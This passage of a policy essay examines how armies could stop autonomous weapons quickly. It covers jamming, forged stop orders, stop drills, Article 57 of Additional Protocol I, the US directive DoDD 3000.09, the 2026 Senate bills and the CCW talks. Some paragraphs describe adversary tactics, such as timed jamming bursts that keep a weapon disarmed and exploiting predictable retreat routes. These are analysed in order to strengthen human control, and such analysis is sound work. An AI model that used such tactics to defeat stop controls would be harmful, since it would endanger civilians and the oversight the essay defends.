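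An enemy who learns that a weapon pauses when it loses contact or its sensors become unreliable has a reason to jam it. Oktenli expects this objection but points out that the enemy is already attacking radios and navigation. Leaving the weapon with full permission would not stop the jamming and would let it fire on poor evidence. He would prefer a weapon that loses only the permissions its evidence no longer supports. It might keep permission to attack some kinds of target that several of its own sensors can identify independently.

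His slow recovery rule, however, makes it easier for an enemy to keep a weapon disarmed. Suppose the enemy jams the weapon for nine seconds out of every ten. If permission returns with the first clean reading, the weapon may fire for one second in ten, at moments the enemy has chosen. If permission returns only after 30 seconds of clean readings, the weapon cannot fire at all. But the enemy can then keep it disarmed by jamming for only one second in every 30, and such short bursts use little power and are hard to locate.

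A defence against incoming drones could not tolerate such interruptions, so designers could require a shorter period of clean data, or let the defence keep firing at objects that approach quickly from a direction where no friendly aircraft should be.

Forged stop orders are a more direct danger. Codes and serial numbers offer some protection. The army can also require stronger proof to resume than to stop, since a forged order to resume lets the weapon fire instead of leaving it idle. One valid code might be enough to stop the weapon, while resuming might require codes from two officers.

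Codes do not help if the enemy captures a console or recruits an officer. Somebody should therefore use a different network to call back the officer named in each stop order, while the weapon holds its fire. If a needless pause did harm at a constant rate, a ten-minute check would do less than one four-hundredth as much harm as a three-day pause. But an enemy would send the forged order just before an attack, when a pause would do more harm than average. A ship's missile defence may therefore need a second officer's agreement even to stop. That officer should be in the same room, so that the extra check takes seconds.

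After several forgeries, it would be safer for a headquarters to cancel the stolen code and leave the other officers' authority in place than to ignore stop orders for a while. Ignoring them may be tempting, but it would expose civilians to the original problem.

An enemy can also exploit what a weapon does when it is suspended. If every suspended drone flies home by the same route, an enemy can wait under that route or follow a drone to its base. If a patrol always leaves when it stops firing, smugglers can trigger a stop and drive through the gap. According to Time, Strategic Air Command changed the point where its aircraft turned back with every mission. An army could likewise give its drones several safe routes and waiting areas, and change them often. It would still have to check each one for hills, aircraft and people below, so the choice could not be completely random.

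### Holding fire while continuing to watch

A suspension can remove a drone's permission to attack and still let it fly, watch the road and relay messages. Oktenli suggests that a weapon could keep tracking a target or move to a better position while it waits. The commander would still have the road under observation, and the six offices would get new pictures of the lorries.

A partial stop also does less harm than a full shutdown if the report turns out to be wrong. If continued surveillance reduces *C* from three wrong attacks to one, the threshold falls from 20% to 1/13, or about 8%. An officer could then hold the system's fire after a report that would not have justified shutting it down.

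If a suspended drone stops firing but its faulty software keeps sending targets to an artillery unit, the software's mistakes can still kill people. The suspension order should therefore also stop the system from nominating targets, or warn everyone who receives them. Similar systems with the same software may need to hold fire as well.

An officer might also limit the stop by target or place, forbidding attacks on lorries but not on tanks, or closing one stretch of road to the system. Such a narrow order makes sense if she knows the cause of the fault. If she doesn't, she should stop all attacks first, because a program that mistakes civilian lorries for military ones may make similar mistakes with tractors or ambulances. She shouldn't have to choose among twenty settings in an emergency. One control could stop all attacks immediately, and she could narrow the order afterwards.

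### Timed stop drills

An army cannot know how quickly it can stop a weapon until it tries. In a useful drill, an examiner secretly introduces a fault and starts timing at that moment, rather than when an alarm sounds. Timing ends only when a separate observer confirms that every part of the system has stopped attacking. The examiner separately records how long it takes to notice the fault, decide to stop the weapon, send the order and carry it out, so that fast radio transmission does not obscure delays at headquarters.

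Some drills should take place at night, at weekends and during a change of crew. Others should disable the usual network or make the first watch officer unavailable. The examiner should include false reports, because a crew that stops the system every time will do very well in a test that contains only real faults. Using an unarmed system or a simulator would avoid exposing troops who depend on the weapon.

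Strategic Air Command practised the reverse task, getting a "go" word to bombers in the air. During a 1958 exercise that kept armed B-52s flying from a base in Maine, headquarters sent frequent radio messages that needed no reply. Burr explains that a different version of such a message would have committed the crews to combat. The messages regularly showed crews that the channel worked, but crews had to distinguish a test from a real order every time. A stop order is easier to practise because a crew that mistakes a drill for a real order only holds its fire.

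A few successful drills are weak evidence that a unit can reliably stop the system in time. If a unit succeeds in 20 drills out of 20, its true success rate could still be as low as 86%, at the 95% confidence level. It would need 59 successes in a row to show a rate of at least 95%, and 299 to show 99%. Units could reach those numbers by combining results from many crews that use the same equipment and procedure. They would have to restart the count after a major software update.

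## What law and military policy require about stopping in time

Armed forces that cannot stop their weapons quickly may be unable to obey the law. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects the victims of war, requires them to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or has special protection, as a hospital does. They must also do so if the attack can be expected to cause excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage.

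The article sets no time limit. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the ICRC considers a similar duty to be part of customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty. In the ICRC's version, each side must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. Much of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about what "feasible" means.

### Could a seventy-two-hour override be lawful?

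It becomes apparent to the commander at 08:00 on Monday that the lorries are civilian. The army might argue that one officer's report does not settle the matter, but the halt comes a full day after the army's own legal adviser has finished work. If the adviser has confirmed that the lorries are civilian, continuing to attack them for that last day would almost certainly breach Article 57.

Responsibility is less clear. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty applies only to people with the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. On that reading, the commander can lawfully wait for permission, and the duty falls on the general, who could have halted the system on Monday if anyone had telephoned. The army can hardly defend itself by saying that its own rules delayed the report until Wednesday night, because any state could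 then escape the duty by giving stop authority only to people who learn of each attack too late.

Lawyers also disagree about how much supervision the article requires. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) described this dispute in a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Some states and experts infer a duty of direct supervision. They argue that if people must be able to call off an attack, somebody has to watch it and have the means to intervene. The sources for this reading include a working paper that Venezuela submitted for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries.

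Other states object that such a duty could outlaw weapons that armies already use, such as missiles that nobody can recall after launch. They argue that the law requires only precautions that are practically possible at the time, given military and humanitarian needs. They also doubt that a human supervisor adds much when fighting happens at machine speed, and say that in air defence a machine may sometimes be better able than a person to take precautions.

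The objection is strong for a missile that cannot receive orders, but it does little to justify the seventy-two-hour procedure. The commander's system could receive a stop order within seconds, and only the army's rules prevent her from sending one. The army could reply that it needs those rules to block forged orders, which are a real military concern, but checking an order does not take three days.

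McFarland notes in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* that humanitarian law, which governs how people fight wars, places its duties on people but does not prescribe any type or amount of human intervention. Anyone who has a duty must still keep the practical ability to fulfil it, which takes enough information about the attack and enough power to change the weapon's behaviour as circumstances change. Until the file reaches theatre headquarters, the commander has the information but cannot change the weapon's behaviour, and the general who can change it does not yet have the information.

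McFarland accepts that the law tolerates some inability to intervene, since armies leave mines in place for long periods without watching them. He suggests treating the question as risk management, in which the responsible person watches for developments that make violations unacceptably likely and responds to them. He considers "runaway failure", in which a system goes wrong and nobody can intervene, to be a risk peculiar to autonomous weapons. A three-day wait for permission creates that risk in a weapon that would otherwise be easy to stop.

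### When an attack starts and ends

The duty to stop also depends on what counts as an "attack". If an attack lasts from activation until somebody switches the system off, the whole patrol is one attack, and the duty to suspend it arises on Monday morning. If each strike on a lorry is a separate attack, it may be over before anyone can cancel it.

Boulanin and colleagues find that the protocol does not settle when an attack starts. Under one approach, it starts when a person or object comes into direct danger, which could be when the weapon selects a target or as early as its activation. Under another, it starts with the act that sets the attack off. For mines, a later treaty suggests that this is the moment somebody places them, and activation is probably the nearest equivalent for an autonomous weapon. A system that is activated elsewhere and starts searching only when it reaches its target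 area may be an exception.

The narrower definition of an attack would not help the commander's army. If each lorry is a new attack, those who plan or decide on attacks must do everything feasible to verify that each target is military, and from Monday morning they have a credible report that the lorries are not.

The definition matters more when a system restarts. A new attack presumably needs a new legal assessment, but a resumed attack may not. An army that suspended its system on Monday could therefore claim on Thursday that the original assessment was still valid. Relying on it would be unwise on a road where the traffic changes every minute. If technicians have changed which vehicles the system may attack, it is also doubtful that the resumed attack is still the same one.

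### Limits set before launch

States that reject a duty of constant supervision still accept that the user must assess an attack in advance. Most seem to think the timing depends on the surroundings. In a static area without civilians, an assessment can stay valid for a long time. Where conditions change quickly or civilians are likely to appear, it must come closer to the moment of attack.

On this view, limits on place, time and type of target can replace an override. A mine that hunts submarines in deep water, or a missile that searches an empty valley for a few minutes, could be lawful even if nobody can stop it. A four-hour patrol that nobody can recall might even be easier to justify than a three-day patrol with a seventy-two-hour override, because the assessment behind it has less time to go out of date. But the argument depends on how well the user can foresee what will enter the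 area, and that is hard to foresee on a public road.

This dispute stems from a more basic one about what humanitarian law is for. Some states and experts think it regulates only effects, so an army may combine humans and machines however it likes if the results are lawful. Others think it also requires people to make the judgements. The seventy-two-hour procedure fails on both views because the system keeps attacking civilians while the people who should be judging the attacks wait for one another.

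A legal review of the weapon might miss the problem. Article 36 of the protocol requires states to review new weapons, but these reviews traditionally concentrate on the weapon's characteristics. A reviewer could find that the commander's system has an excellent stop switch and never see the rule about who may press it. A legal adviser looking at a particular operation is more likely to come across that rule.

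### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main U.S. policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It sets no specific time limit for stopping a weapon, although the Pentagon sets deadlines elsewhere, as in its counter-drone memorandum. The directive mainly requires designs to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack.

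A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. This requirement protects people only from faults that the machine can detect. The commander's system is on the right road at the right time, attacking what it classifies as the right kind of lorry, so the requirement does not trigger a stop or a request for input.

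The directive also covers faults that a person notices. The controls must show the system's status and give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. The department must design any weapon that uses AI so that people can disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways. These rules do not ensure that the operator has permission to deactivate the system.

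The nearest thing to a time limit is in the directive's glossary, which defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one designed to let operators intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has failed. This is close to the condition that override latency must be shorter than the harm window, but the limit is unacceptable damage rather than the first irreversible harm.

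The definition has practical consequences because some operator-supervised weapons do not need approval from senior officials. These include weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target equipment and not people. If an operator had to wait seventy-two hours to stop such a weapon, it would be hard to argue that she was supervising it in the directive's sense. A lawyer might reply that the definition concerns the weapon's design, which includes a working switch.

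The current directive, issued in 2023, is weaker on lost communications than the 2012 version it replaced. The 2012 version required designers of semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, to ensure that those on uncrewed platforms would not select new targets if the link failed. The current directive has no such rule. It mentions jamming and degraded communications only as possible causes of failure, and requires designers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". A weapon that keeps its permission to fire after losing its link therefore does not automatically violate the policy.

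Autonomous weapons outside the exempt categories need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. The commander's patrol would need these approvals unless its only task was to defend other uncrewed vehicles against attack. Before fielding, the reviewers must examine procedures and training as well as the weapon itself, and confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough for "timely correction" of unintended behaviour. A rule that kept the weapon firing for three days after somebody reported a fault ought to fail that review.

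The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The weapon must still comply with the law of war and the general rules on human judgement, time and area limits, and deactivation, but the reviewing officials no longer check whether it does.

### The update ordered in 2026

The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that the directive was last revised in January 2023. President Trump ordered another revision on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue the update and requires a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it.

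In describing the update, the memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A three-day procedure could meet that definition, which doesn't require the action to be prompt. The update must also ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. That requirement could protect an operator's delegated power to stop a weapon, or it could strengthen the case for making her ask her superiors first.

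Another provision requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which the military depends without the government's knowledge and approval. Soldiers have good reason to want this, because a supplier could otherwise switch off their equipment during a battle. But a company that discovered a dangerous fault in its targeting software could not stop the weapon on its own. It would have to persuade someone in government to act, so a quick way of reaching an officer with stop authority would become more important.

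Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that the definitions need an update instead. One useful change would be for the definition of operator supervision to require that an army's procedures, as well as the weapon's design, let the operator intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. An operator who had to wait three days for permission would then clearly not meet the definition. However, the public might not see every change, because the memorandum provides for a classified annex.

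### Targeting doctrine and the new command

American targeting doctrine is changing in a way that makes stop authority more important. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The document is unclassified, but the military has not released it. It envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate them now. It also suggests that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

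On Sharkey's scale, this would be a move towards L4, where the person supervises and can abort. The document says that relying on AI alone poses "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, but according to Bloomberg it supplies none. It does make commanders responsible for the timing and effects of attacks in their area, whatever automated tools they use.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This may be compatible with the new chapter, since the official was describing present practice and the chapter concerns the future. But the Phalanx gun already selects and fires at missiles in its automatic mode, so the official's statement can be accurate only if the gun's older software does not count as AI.

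Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which the Pentagon wants to begin operating by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the command's approved mission, which concerns building and sustaining uncrewed systems and does not assign stop authority. If the headquarters later helps run operations, it could become another office that must agree before a unit can halt its own drones.

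### Two Senate bills

Two bills that US senators put forward in 2026 would write much of the directive into law. Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, on 8 June. Chris Coons and Jack Reed put forward the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. The deactivation provisions in both bills specify no time in seconds or hours, whereas ARI proposes a five-second pause before an attack.

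| Issue | HALO Act | Coons and Reed's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Clear procedures for operators to terminate and disable all weapon functions | A means for people to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves illegally or in unintended ways |
| Watching | Feedback on the system's status in real time or close to it | Consistent monitoring of deployed weapons that use AI |
| Defences against sudden or massed attacks | Usually exempt from senior review, but not from the rules on stopping | Exempt from both |
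| How long an approval lasts | Until the weapon or its use changes materially | Three years |

The HALO Act comes closer to suspending a weapon first and reviewing it afterwards. A weapon that could not complete an engagement within its limits would have to break off, and could not prepare for another until an operator and a commander had assessed what was wrong and recommended changes. As with the directive, this automatic halt would not help if the weapon failed to detect its own error. In that case, people would have to use the manual procedures.

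The bill could cause confusion about who may stop the weapon. It gives ultimate control over the use of force to a "designated commander", whom it defines as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the system. That officer may be the hardest to reach. Congress could avoid the problem by adding that any trained operator may stop the weapon without the designated commander's approval.

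The HALO Act would also revive the lost-communications rule of 2012 and extend it to fully autonomous weapons. An uncrewed weapon that lost its link could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The wording leaves some doubt about whether selecting a general type of target in advance is enough. If it is, an operator who had selected "military lorries" before the patrol would have allowed the commander's system to keep attacking them after it lost contact.

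Defences that cover a densely populated area or essential civilian infrastructure would lose their exemption from senior review. Reviewers would have to certify that such a weapon can distinguish military targets from civilians even with many objects in view. But crowded airspace, like that over Iraq in 2003, would not by itself trigger the review.

The bill is disappointing on the time that operators need, because tests only "may include" checks that people have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject a recommendation. Making those checks compulsory would produce some of the evidence that Mysyshyn asked for in her testimony.

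Coons and Reed would let the Pentagon use a weapon that nobody monitors continuously if the defence secretary finds it safer and more reliable for its task than supervised alternatives. The secretary would have to notify the congressional defence committees, and any of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. This would give Congress plenty of time to veto a type of weapon, but no veto over any particular attack.

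An exempt weapon would also not need the means of deactivation that the bill otherwise requires. The exemption goes too far in this respect, because a weapon that is safer than the alternatives on average can still go wrong, and somebody will then need to switch it off. Senators could drop the requirement for constant monitoring in these cases but still require a means of deactivation.

### International commitments

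In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have since endorsed. They commit to safeguards against failures, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration's wording resembles that of the American directive, and it also sets no time limit. It is not legally binding, so its effect depends on what each government writes into its own procedures.

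States have discussed binding rules since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. In 2019 they agreed that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, but they did not agree on how much human control it requires.

The CCW's latest review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the member states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument. The experts will also recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

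About 100 states supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters reporting. Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a treaty to prohibit or restrict lethal autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings that week.

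Support is wider outside the CCW. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to an ICRC statement that Anews quotes. The ICRC wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. Treaty supporters also worry about time, and Brazil's ambassador complained that the technology is moving faster than diplomacy.

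Opponents of a treaty have long argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. Boulanin and colleagues found that some states also consider a general requirement for live supervision impractical. The commander's case partly supports the argument that existing law is sufficient, because Article 57 already forbids the army to continue attacking the lorries. But the article does not require armies to give the authority to stop an attack to someone who can use it in time, and the American policies do not clearly require this either.

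A new instrument could fill that gap without setting a time limit in seconds for every weapon. It could require each state to name people who may stop a weapon immediately, and to show in tests that their orders take effect in time to prevent harm. If this rule applied only to weapons that can receive orders after launch, it would not outlaw the missiles that opponents want to protect. The experts have until 2028 to propose such an instrument, and any member state could still block it.
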